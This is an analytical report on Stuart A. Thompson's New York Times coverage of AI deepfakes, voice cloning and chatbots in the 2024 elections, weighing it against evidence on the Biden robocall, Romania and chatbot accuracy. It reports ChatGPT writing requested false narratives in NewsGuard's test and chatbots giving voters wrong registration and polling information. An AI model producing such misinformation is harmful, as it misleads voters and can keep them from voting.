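# Stuart A. Thompson on AI deepfakes and misinformation in the 2024 elections

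## What Thompson reported before the 2024 vote

Stuart A. Thompson is a reporter at The New York Times who covers misinformation and artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote a series of articles, most of them with colleagues, about how new AI tools might affect politics. Software that could write fluent text or copy a person's voice had reached the general public in late 2022, and 2024 would bring national votes in the United States and more than 50 other countries. In June 2025 he and his colleague Steven Lee Myers concluded that AI had begun to damage elections. Many researchers think it made little difference. Judging who is closer to right starts with reading the early articles and separating the reporters' own forecasts from those of the people they interviewed.

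Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt or from samples. According to the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact, it does this by identifying patterns in existing data. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Many people use the word more loosely. A 2020 primer from the US Government Accountability Office, a watchdog agency that works for Congress, includes any realistic video, photo or audio recording altered with AI, and Thompson has applied the word to videos of invented newsreaders. A cheapfake is content made misleading without AI, for example through cropping, slowing or a false caption. Misinformation is false or misleading content, regardless of intent, and is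 called disinformation when people spread it to deceive.

### From graphics to misinformation

Thompson worked in graphics before he covered disinformation. He rose to graphics director at The Wall Street Journal, where he oversaw more than two dozen editors and developers, according to the Times announcement that Editor & Publisher ran as *Stuart Thompson joins Business at The New York Times*. He joined the Times in 2017 to build an interactive graphics unit for its Opinion section, and later ran that section's visual journalism. In January 2021 he published a first-person account of three weeks inside an audio chat room for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, using sound clips instead of written quotations. Late that year he moved to the technology desk to cover disinformation. Roush's *Thompson to cover disinformation for NY Times tech team* quotes him as saying on Twitter that he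 was "increasingly obsessed with" the topic.

The move also changed what he could write in his own voice. He told journalism students, in a talk covered in Storybench's *The New York Times’ Stuart A. Thompson on opinion writing*, that opinion writers can offer their own analysis of events where news reporters may hesitate. In news articles, predictions usually have to come from an expert. He also gained regular co-authors. A 2022 staff memo on the trade site Talking Biz News lists Tiffany Hsu, Myers and Thompson as the paper's misinformation reporters.

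*Disinformation Researchers Raise Alarms About A.I. Chatbots* (Hsu and Thompson, 2023) described an experiment by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online misinformation. Its researchers took 100 false narratives from before 2022 and asked ChatGPT to write them up as news articles, essays and television scripts. The chatbot complied about 80 percent of the time, and Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, predicted that it would be the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation the internet had ever seen. When The New York Times repeated the experiment with a sample of the same questions, ChatGPT responded with disinformation to only 33 percent of them. NewsGuard replied that developers were constantly adjusting the program, which is probably right and means the 80 percent figure was out of date within weeks. Both tests measured only whether ChatGPT would write a falsehood on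 request, not whether anyone would read or believe it.

For *How Easy Is It to Fool A.I.-Detection Tools?*, the Times also ran more than 100 synthetic images and real photographs through five detection services that promise to tell them apart. It found that the services were improving quickly but sometimes failed.

TechnoLynx's *AI Faces vs Real* (2024) credits Thompson with a quiz, published that January, that asked people to tell AI-generated faces from photographs of real ones. It had ten images. A writer at the blog Balloon Juice was struck by the research he cited alongside it, which found that the more confident people were in an answer, the more likely they were to be wrong. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University have since found much the same in a test of 125 people, 36 of them with exceptional memories for faces. Most overrated their own ability, according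 to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. Thompson still makes the quizzes, and Hsu told Katie Glueck in a 2026 Times interview, *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, that she finds it harder and harder to get a respectable score.

It is unclear what a quiz score implies for an election. Someone taking the quiz knows that some of the faces are fake and sees each one without context. A voter scrolling through a feed gets no such warning, but can see a caption and an account name, and has some idea of what the politician is likely to say.

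### Cheap video, early 2023

*Making Deepfakes Gets Cheaper and Easier Thanks to A.I.* (Thompson, 2023) is the earliest of the deepfake articles, and Thompson wrote it alone. It began with a TikTok advertisement in which the podcaster Joe Rogan and a guest, Andrew Huberman, appeared to recommend a "libido-boosting" coffee. Experts told Thompson that Rogan's voice was probably synthetic. Huberman's remarks came from an unrelated interview. The article's main point was that putting one person's face on another had once required elaborate software, but a phone app could now do similar work for little or no money. Thompson called these clips cheapfakes even though AI had helped to make them, which is a wider use of the word than this report's.

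Thompson's political example was a February 2023 video in which President Biden seemed to announce a military draft for the war between Russia and Ukraine. The team of Jack Posobiec, a right-wing influencer, had made it with AI, and Posobiec said so in a segment explaining it. A conservative Twitter account then posted about the video as breaking news without indicating that it was fake, and the tweet drew more than eight million views. This is the article's best evidence of political deception, though the account's omission of Posobiec's disclosure contributed as much to the deception as the software did.

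Thompson wrote that it was hard to tell whether the coffee advertisement had convinced anyone, and that it got far more attention after people had flagged it as an impressive fake. Meme-makers and marketers still made most of the new videos. The article's election forecast came from Ravit Dotan, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, who said of AI fakery and the coming American vote, "It's going to be an issue."

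### How the voices on TikTok worked

In October 2023, Thompson turned to faked audio in *‘A.I. Obama’ and Fake Newscasters*, written with Sapna Maheshwari for The New York Times. Their lead example was a TikTok video in which a voice much like Barack Obama's spoke words he had never said, responding to a conspiracy theory about the death of his former chef.

Voice cloning makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice that can speak any text. The user starts with a recording of the target, and 10 to 15 seconds is usually enough, according to *Deepfake Videos Have Gone Mainstream*, a post by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. The program picks out the characteristics of that voice and applies them to a model that can already turn text into speech, so the sample has to supply only what is particular to the speaker. The user then types a script and gets a recording. To make a video, a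 lip-sync program adjusts the mouth in real footage to match the new audio. Adobe demonstrated a prototype in 2016 that needed about 20 minutes of speech, but never released it. ElevenLabs, a start-up, released a much faster tool to the public in late 2022. Users of the message board 4chan soon used it to generate a reading of an antisemitic text in the voice of the actor Emma Watson, and the company responded by restricting cloning to paying customers.

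The Obama clip came from a network of accounts that NewsGuard had uncovered. Palmer (2023), in *AI Voice Technology Used to Create Conspiracy Videos on TikTok, at Scale*, counted 17 accounts that had posted about 5,000 videos since June, with 336 million views and 14.5 million likes. Thirteen of the accounts imitated news outlets, television shows or well-known TikTok accounts. The videos were mostly celebrity gossip, along with claims that Oprah Winfrey trafficked in slaves and that the Covid-19 vaccine had left the actor Jamie Foxx paralyzed and blind. NewsGuard saw no obvious political agenda in them but worried about imitators. Jack Brewster, an editor there, told the Times that such accounts could build a large following on rumor and then "dip their toe into more conspiratorial content."

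Those totals cover everything the network posted, and NewsGuard wrote only that "many" of the videos had AI voices. Much of the AI audio was narration that didn't imitate anyone famous. NewsGuard matched the narrator of the Obama video to a stock voice that ElevenLabs lists as "Natasha – Valley Girl", so only the Obama passage in it was a deepfake. That video had about 50,700 views, roughly one in every 6,600 that the network received. Thompson and Maheshwari reported the network's hundreds of millions of views but not the video's own count. They called the Obama voice "a convincing fake", while Palmer had described the same audio as "robotic" and "clearly AI-generated". Both articles point to comments from viewers who seemed to believe the stories, which shows that some people were fooled, but not how many.

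Posing as a news organization may have mattered more than the voices did. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions*, published in October 2025, documented accounts with a combined 5.5 million followers. They had mostly done nothing more sophisticated than use an outlet's logo.

### Detectors and labels

ElevenLabs offered a detector that estimates how likely it is that an audio file was made with the company's own software. When a NewsGuard analyst uploaded sound from the Obama video, the detector put the likelihood at 98 percent. It also correctly identified clips from the TikTok accounts as synthetic when The New York Times tested it, but it failed when the paper added music or distorted the audio. The detector presumably relies on faint traces that the generator leaves in the sound, which other sounds can hide. Background music is common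 on TikTok, so a video could evade detection without its maker trying. The detector also recognized only ElevenLabs' output, and 4chan users had said in early 2023 that they would build their own voice cloner from open-source code.

Some companies were exploring watermarks, inaudible signals that the generator embeds in everything it makes. Other people wanted AI companies to refuse to clone politicians. Both ideas rely on the toolmaker's cooperation, so neither would stop someone who built their own cloning tool.

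TikTok's main response at that point was a label. It already required users to disclose realistic AI-made scenes, and on September 19, 2023, it gave them a label for doing so. A week later, none of the videos that NewsGuard had identified carried it. David Rand, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom TikTok had consulted on the wording, told the Times he expected little from the label because people who mean to deceive are "not going to put the label on their stuff." He thought automatic detection would help more, at least in the short term. The Times's own experiment with music suggests that even this was optimistic for 2023. His objection to labels held up better. In *TikTok is allowing users to spread manipulated videos of Biden*, a May 2024 article for the watchdog group Media Matters, Winstanley and Carter (2024) reported finding unlabeled clips to which someone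 had added the sound of a crowd jeering the president with obscenities, an edit that doesn't require AI.

Two sentences in the October article forecast political harm in the reporters' own voice. In the first, they wrote that audio fakes were "threatening to turbocharge political disinformation ahead of the 2024 election". They supported this by reporting that the tools were cheap and good, that watchdogs were noticing more videos with AI voices, and that NewsGuard had found a large network using them, though for gossip. The article contains no count of political fakes. In the second, they wrote that the technology "could profoundly sway viewers", citing a remark by Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, that audio and video are "perhaps more sticky in our memories than text". Remembering a clip is different from changing one's vote over it. The article's warning about what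 people could now do was well founded, but it offered almost no evidence of how the technology would affect voters.

### Weaker defenses in a crowded year

Two weeks before the TikTok story, on September 29, 2023, Thompson and Hsu published *Fact Checkers Take Stock of Their Efforts* in the Times. They used an annual census by the Duke University Reporters' Lab to show that the number of fact-checking sites had grown from 11 in 2008 to 424 at the end of 2022, then slipped to 417. Twenty sites had opened in 2022, compared with 83 in 2019. Many sites depended on money from Meta, Facebook's owner, and Yoel Roth, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, warned that a cut to Meta's program could "decimate an entire industry". X, formerly Twitter, was relying on unpaid users to write corrections and cutting half of its team on election disinformation, according to The Information, a technology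 news site. When PolitiFact gave ChatGPT 40 claims that its staff had already researched, the chatbot made a mistake, declined to answer or reached a different verdict on half of them.

The worries about money proved sound, but the timing was wrong. Ryan (2026) reports in *2026 census* that the number of active fact-checkers rose to a peak of 464 in 2024, so the field was close to its largest when Americans voted. The number then fell to 437 by June 2026. In 2025, more than 30 projects stopped and 10 began. Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that 45.3 percent of organizations lost revenue that year and 67.2 percent considered themselves vulnerable.

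Hsu and Thompson opened their Times article with a discouraging poll, in which three in ten Americans still believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election, the same share as nearly three years earlier. A response in Nieman Lab, Harvard's publication on journalism, objected that informing the public is only part of what fact-checkers do. Politicians tend to be more careful when they know someone is checking, and in Kenya the police apologized after fact-checkers at the news agency AFP caught them using unrelated protest photographs. The Times article also included a more optimistic view from Claire Wardle of Brown University, who said that misinformation in the 2022 midterms had been less toxic than people feared, and that most audiences are "pretty good at figuring this all out."

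The opening of *Elections and Disinformation Are Colliding Like Never Before in 2024*, which Hsu, Thompson and Myers published on January 9, 2024, is much less optimistic. They argued that billions of people, around half of the world's population by some estimates, were about to vote just as AI was advancing, foreign states were running influence campaigns, extremism was surging and social media companies were shrinking their election teams. On this view, AI could matter without being the largest danger, because it made material cheaper to produce for states and extremists that already had a motive, while platforms had fewer people to catch it.

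The claims about AI had become stronger since October, however. In the opening paragraphs, which Political Wire reproduced, the three reporters wrote that AI "has supercharged disinformation efforts and distorted perceptions of reality." They were describing as fact what had been presented as a threat three months earlier, although nothing in the 2023 articles had measured such an effect. Within two weeks there was at least a concrete case to examine, when New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

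## Robocalls, campaign images and chatbot answers in 2024

The New Hampshire calls went out on the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. No article by Thompson can be confirmed about the calls, that year's AI campaign images or the accuracy of chatbots' voting advice. NBC News, the Associated Press, NPR and the BBC did much of the reporting on the calls and images, and Proof News helped run an early test of the chatbots.

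### The fake Biden call

The fullest account of the call is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, fined the man responsible. A copy of Biden's voice complained that Republicans wanted Democrats to take part in the Republican primary, and used one of his favorite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey." It continued, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." The script doesn't state outright that people who vote in a primary lose their vote in November, but the FCC and state prosecutors took it to mean that, and "save your vote" does suggest it.

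The calls also appeared to come from someone local. Through a trick known as spoofing, the caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was running a write-in campaign for Biden, who wasn't on the ballot because of a dispute between the Democratic Party and the state. Sullivan told Keith, in *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden*, that she was out to dinner when she noticed 10 missed calls, including one from a woman who said Joe Biden had phoned her.

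Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged all of it over a weekend. He found Sullivan's number in campaign finance filings, and later told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. On Saturday he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, who made the audio with ElevenLabs' software and received $150. Carpenter showed NBC News how he had made it in less than 20 minutes for $1, according to The Daily Beast's *Magician Says Dem Operative Hired Him to Make Fake Biden Robocall*. ElevenLabs had restricted voice cloning to paying customers a year earlier, but a price of $1 was not much of an obstacle.

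In early estimates, Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, put the number of calls between 5,000 and 25,000, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024), while NHPR's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (2024) gave a figure of roughly 20,000 people. The best available figure is 9,581, an exact count the FCC later got by subpoenaing the companies that placed the calls. That count includes any calls that went to answering machines, so fewer people probably heard the whole message.

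When the story broke on Monday morning, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to an article with the comment "shhhhhhh", and Carpenter has said that Kramer asked him to delete their emails. Kramer took responsibility only after Carpenter went to NBC News in February. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that he had wanted to give the country a wake-up call about AI, and that about $500 had bought him $5 million worth of media coverage. He had done work for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but he said he had acted alone, and the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. The robocall did bring publicity and new attention from regulators, but a demonstration would not have required calling thousands of real voters or using the phone number of a woman who was trying to get them to the polls.

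The $6 million fine was more directly for spoofing the caller's number than for cloning Biden's voice. The FCC acted under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans misleading caller ID information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call is about. It treated the cloned voice as evidence of that intent. The commission charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. In February 2024 it had also ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices cover AI-generated voices. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

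In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges that went to trial. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) had announced 26 charges, half for felony voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party didn't recognize the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, since Biden was not a declared candidate there and the message never gave his name. Jurors "apparently agreed", wrote Ramer (2025) in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. If so, they based the verdict on legal definitions, and it is little evidence of how dangerous the call was.

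However, Kramer lost a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three individual voters. In November 2025 a federal judge entered judgment against him on all four claims and barred him from sending deceptive AI robocalls about elections. Kramer never appeared in court to contest the evidence. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay the $22,500 awarded to the three voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC.

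None of these proceedings showed that the call had kept anyone at home. The FCC found "substantial harm" without giving any evidence about turnout, which it didn't need because the law requires only intent. Kramer argued that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but Biden could still have lost some votes because of the call. One recipient, 73-year-old Gail Huntley, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2024) that she recognized the voice as Biden's but quickly realized the call was a scam because what he was saying made no sense. She still planned to write in his name. News coverage also began the day before the polls opened. The effect was probably small, but nobody seems to have measured it.

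### Campaign images

The robocall could work only if people believed Biden was speaking, but most of the AI images that drew attention in 2024 could work even if people didn't believe they were real.

The closest equivalents to the robocall were pictures of Donald Trump with Black supporters who did not exist. The BBC reported in March 2024 that Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host in Florida, and his team had made one of Trump with his arms around a group of smiling Black women. Another, of Trump on a porch with young Black men, came from a satirical account. It spread widely after someone reposted it with a false caption saying that he had stopped his motorcade to meet them. The 2023 video of Biden announcing a draft had become deceptive in the same way. The BBC found no evidence linking the pictures to Trump's campaign, but they were plausible, and anyone who took them for photographs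 would have been misled about who was supporting him.

The Taylor Swift images are harder to classify. In August 2024 Trump posted a picture of the singer dressed as Uncle Sam, with the false claim that she had endorsed him, along with pictures of young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts. The Swift picture was clearly fake, according to WBHM's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024), but the endorsement was a specific factual claim, and a fan who scrolled past quickly might have believed it. Trump later said that other people had made the images and that he knew nothing else about them. Ara Merjian, an art historian at New York University, argued in OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) that a comic-book drawing of Swift endorsing Trump would not have caused a scandal. The best-documented consequence of the images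 was that Swift cited them, and the misinformation they spread, as one reason for endorsing Kamala Harris.

Shortly before the Democratic convention, Trump posted a picture of Harris addressing a communist rally under a hammer and sickle. The picture was mockery, and probably few people thought the rally had taken place. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told NPR (2024) that AI is good at turning written claims into visual metaphors, and he saw such images as a new version of familiar political satire. Trump's supporters also made flattering pictures that showed him riding a lion or as a bodybuilder, and he often reshared their work.

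Some pictures were obviously fake but still helped spread a false story. At the debate on September 10, Trump repeated the baseless claim that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. His Truth Social account then shared an AI image of him on a luxury jet among cats and white ducks, and another of kittens holding a sign that asked people to vote for Trump so that nobody would eat them. Francesca Tripodi, who studies online propaganda, told the Associated Press in another story carried by Fortune (2024) that there was nothing humorous about memes that amplify the claim.

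These pictures show a limit in how Thompson and others had tested AI fakery in 2023 and early 2024. His quiz and the Times's trial of detection services both measured whether people or software could tell a synthetic picture from a real one. Viewers already knew the kitten image was AI-made, so a perfect detector would only have confirmed that, without checking the claim about the migrants.

Democrats also made AI images, including some of Trump in handcuffs and running from the police. But Trump's side appears to have used the technology more, and the Harris campaign mostly kept to memes that didn't need AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Helping to Shape the 2024 Presidential Race* (2024).

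### What chatbots told voters

Chatbots posed a different problem because they could mislead voters without anyone intending it. On January 25, 2024, two days after the New Hampshire primary, more than 40 election officials and AI experts tested five of the models that chatbots run on: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. They asked each model 26 questions that a voter might ask and rated the 130 answers. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), a majority of raters judged 51 percent of the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful. GPT-4 did best by a wide margin, while Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral each got more than 60 percent wrong.

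Llama 2 gave the most memorable wrong answer, that Californians can vote by text message, which no American state allows. An error about Nevada could have done more damage, because it was easier to believe. Four of the five models left out the state's same-day registration and gave a cutoff weeks before the election, so an unregistered voter who asked in the final days might have given up. Gemini said that the zip code of a mostly Black area of Philadelphia had no voting precinct. Every reviewer found all five models' answers accurate on only one question, which came from an imagined voter who worried that the 2020 election had been stolen and wanted evidence to share with people who disagreed. Proof News suspected, reasonably, that the companies had prepared for that topic.

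The testers reached the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which software developers use to build models into their own products. An ordinary user of a company's chatbot might have received a different answer. Meta called the results "meaningless" for this reason. It said that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that its public assistant, Meta AI, had mostly answered the same questions by directing users to official sources. Proof News replied that voters could encounter these models in other companies' apps without knowing it, and that the chatbot services Perplexity Labs and Poe already used Llama 2. Meta was right that the 51 percent figure doesn't describe its own assistant, but the results weren't meaningless, because other companies were offering the model to the public.

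NBC News later reported on a larger test by the company GroundTruthAI, which put 216 questions to models from Google and OpenAI and found 27 percent of 2,784 responses wrong. The two tests used different questions, models and scoring, so comparing their error rates can't establish whether chatbots improved in between.

The companies mostly responded by referring voters to other sources. In December 2023, Google had said it would restrict the election questions its chatbot would answer. OpenAI promised in January to direct voters to CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers in the Proof News test mentioned the site. In February, Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to Claude would bring up a link to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting site. These safeguards didn't necessarily extend to the companies' APIs, and Anthropic said its own did not. In August, five secretaries of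 state asked Elon Musk to make similar changes to Grok, the chatbot on X, according to The Independent's *X's AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*. Shortly before the election, Perplexity instead launched a page that answered voters' questions with data from the Associated Press and a voting nonprofit. It was the only major AI company to do so, according to the Abundance Institute's *Part V*.

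### Thompson's test of Grok

Thompson wrote about chatbots again in September 2025 in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, with Kate Conger and other colleagues at the Times. To examine political slant, the reporters asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago.

They recreated the older versions of Grok using system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user types a question. They ran Grok through its API with the prompts that xAI, Musk's AI company, had used at different times to see how its answers changed, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Supplying those prompts partly answered the objection Meta had raised to the 2024 test.

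By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk complained and promised to fix the answer by morning. It changed almost at once to low fertility rates, as WBUR (2025) recounts. Later adjustments moved Grok back toward neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

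This is good evidence that an owner can shift a chatbot's politics within days by editing its instructions, though the leftward movement suggests that the control is imprecise. The test doesn't show whether Grok gave voters correct information, such as registration deadlines, because survey questions about topics like the size of government have no correct answer. It also came ten months after the 2024 election and didn't measure whether Grok had changed anyone's opinion.

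### Accuracy and use by 2026

The best recent evidence on AI answers about voting comes from *AI and Elections* (2026), by the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit. The center tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. In September and October 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a verifiable factual error. The center collected another 402 responses in January and February 2026 and found no errors.

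Chatbots have become more accurate since 2024, but by less than a fall in the error rate from 51 percent to zero suggests. Proof News counted an answer as inaccurate when most of a panel voted that way, which could include misleading answers, while States United counted only claims it could show to be false. Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions partway through the second round. At least 79 of the 402 responses were only lists of links, which contain no errors because they make no claims. These lists don't affect ChatGPT's improvement, however.

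When asked about polling places in 2024, Gemini gave inaccurate answers for six of seven zip codes, often with long lists of wrong addresses. In 2026, all of Google's summaries answering such questions mentioned the state's election website, as did 88 percent of ChatGPT's answers. On other topics, ChatGPT mentioned the state site only about a third of the time. It also left out at least one declared candidate in 89 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United said that a voter might see one Republican and one Democrat and conclude that nobody else was running.

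About half of American adults used chatbots in June 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center surveys that States United cites, and 60 percent said they read the AI summaries above their search results. The New York Times suggested in July 2026 that the coming midterms might be the first American elections in which voters used AI "in meaningful numbers". If so, the chatbots were least accurate when relatively few voters were using them.

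## The 2025 judgment that AI had begun to damage elections

The boldest claim about AI's effect on elections came in June 2025, when Myers and Thompson wrote in *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy* that generative AI had begun to affect election results. They attributed this judgment, which concerned fabricated pictures, video and audio more than chatbots, to "officials and experts". In January 2024 they and Hsu had already written that AI was distorting people's perceptions, and the 2025 article extends that warning to election results.

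The argument is roughly that free tools have produced many fake photos and videos, which anonymous accounts can spread with little risk. Governments that want to interfere abroad, such as Russia, China and Iran, once had to pay many people to write posts, often in stilted language. AI lets them work much faster and on a far larger scale. In Romania, government officials said a Russian operation that used AI had tainted a presidential election, and a court threw out the result. Officials and experts also warned that the technology was undermining faith in elections generally.

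The reporters make two of the strongest claims themselves. They write that AI had strengthened antigovernment feeling, especially on the far right, which had surged in Germany, Poland and Portugal. But far-right parties were growing in Europe before these tools existed, and the presence of fakes during their rise doesn't show that the fakes contributed much to it. The reporters also write that AI had played "a decisive role" in Romania's result, the first time they said this had happened in a major election.

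### The count behind the article

The article's main figures come from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an organization of scientists based in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. The panel recorded 215 incidents and found at least one in 80 percent of the countries. Political candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents, and foreign actors produced 20 percent. Another 46 percent had no known source. In 69 percent of the incidents, AI was "described as having a harmful role".

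The panel tried to capture every reported political use of generative AI, working from media coverage around the world, according to a press release from IPIE (2025). Myers and Thompson also list government statements and research among its sources. The incidents range from deepfakes to voter targeting and include coordinated campaigns, so the total combines events of very different sizes. The press release describes the harmful cases as "portrayed as" harmful, which suggests that the 69 percent figure reflects how other people described the incidents, not damage the panel established itself.

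This is good evidence that political use of AI was widespread in 2024, but it can't show how many votes changed. An incident enters the database because somebody reported it, regardless of how many people saw the fake. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to know who saw the fake, whether they believed it and how they would otherwise have voted. The panel acknowledged that AI's impact on any particular election "remains difficult to measure". Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information and found that few measured impact.

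News coverage also probably makes the harmful share look too large. News outlets report forged videos of candidates but usually don't report speeches that software has translated into another language. Campaigns have little incentive to disclose their use of AI, as the German Council on Foreign Relations noted in *AI Democracy Initiative*, so the panel must have missed many ordinary uses. Inga Kristina Trauthig, who led the survey, told The New York Times that harmful misuse had "largely eclipsed" the technology's potential benefits in 2024. A count of reported incidents is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

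The totals also depend heavily on what researchers count. The German Marshall Fund, which tracked only deepfakes, found 133 in 30 countries. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* identifies a "significant deepfake campaign" in 39 percent of elections since the fall of 2023, about half the panel's 80 percent. Even the same number can give opposite impressions. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* refers to "just 215 instances" in the panel's data, though it wrongly treats all of them as deepfake disinformation.

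Myers and Thompson acknowledged benign uses. In *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025), the Oman Observer's version of their article, they wrote that candidates used AI for themselves in 25 percent of the panel's cases, to translate speeches into local dialects and to identify groups of voters to reach. The panel was counting who produced the material, so a candidate's fake picture of an opponent would fall into the same 25 percent, though the wording makes the figure sound like a share of harmless uses. Creating content accounted for 90 percent of all incidents, which leaves only about 22 for everything else, including any that were purely about finding voters.

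The article gives a clearer example from India. Citing researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, the reporters wrote that Indian campaigns commonly cloned their own candidates to address voters and encourage party workers. These clones use much the same technology as the fake Biden call, but with the candidate's consent. Classifying uses only as harmful or harmless can obscure such differences. In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) instead sorted uses from the 2024 elections by purpose, with categories such as informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming and defaming.

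### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with 22.94 percent of the vote. He had polled below 1 percent at the start of the month and reported spending nothing on his campaign. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) reports that the Constitutional Court validated the result on December 2 after a partial recount. On December 4, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. The court annulled the entire election on December 6, two days before the runoff.

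The court held that one candidate's "non-transparent and manipulatory use" of digital technologies and artificial intelligence had put the others at a disadvantage, according to the summary in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). The court also objected to the misuse of social media algorithms, campaign material without the required labels and undeclared funding, as Dobrescu (2025) explains in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. It relied on the declassified notes for its facts, but these contain very little about AI.

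The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) gives the fullest description of the TikTok campaign. It describes a network of 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Supporters learned from a channel on the messaging app Telegram which videos, hashtags and emoji to post. They were also told to record clips from their screens and alter them so that TikTok would treat the copies as original. One Romanian user paid $381,000 in a month to people whose accounts were promoting Georgescu.

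The operation also used paid influencers. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* describes more than 100 of them, with about eight million active followers in total. They received a script about the qualities of an ideal president and roughly 390 lei (about €78) per 20,000 followers. Most did not know they were helping a particular candidate. Other accounts, some apparently fake, then filled the comments under their videos with Georgescu's name.

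Neither of these notes mentions AI. The Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) says Russia uses it to produce content quickly, make deepfakes of candidates it opposes and tailor propaganda to individuals, but gives no example of AI-made material in Georgescu's campaign. Somebody may well have used a chatbot to write some of the comments, though copying and pasting would also have worked.

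The court may have been thinking of TikTok's recommendation system, which is AI in a broad sense because it learns from users' behavior what to show them. Recommendations were central to the campaign. The coordinated posts and comments were meant to make Georgescu register as a rising trend, so that the system would show his videos to people who had never looked for him. But a recommendation system isn't generative AI, which is the technology blamed in the article's opening sentence. If recommendations and automated accounts counted, Romania would also be a doubtful "first", because bots were already common in the 2016 American presidential campaign, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*.

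Madalina Botan, a professor in Bucharest, told Myers and Thompson there was no question the technology was "being used for obviously malevolent purposes". She also said its mechanics were sophisticated enough to make content go viral very quickly. Her own account of how that happened in Romania is mostly about coordination. *The Power of Algorithmic Propaganda in Romanian Elections* (Botan, 2025), a set of slides based on an unfinished student research project she supervised, describes scripts that opened fake accounts and reposted videos, along with paid influencers and Telegram volunteers who were told the work would take no more than 30 minutes a day. She doesn't list generative AI among the methods.

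It is also uncertain how much the TikTok campaign affected the vote. The interior ministry wrote that it had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, and that the surge to hundreds of millions of views came afterward. That is hard to reconcile with the intelligence service's account of a network at full strength from November 11. VIGINUM, France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, reviewed the evidence in *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) and judged the campaign a sophisticated manipulation, but cautioned that a candidate's overexposure online is not enough to explain why people voted for him. However, Georgescu had taken part in no televised debates, and it is difficult to see how he could have risen so fast without TikTok.

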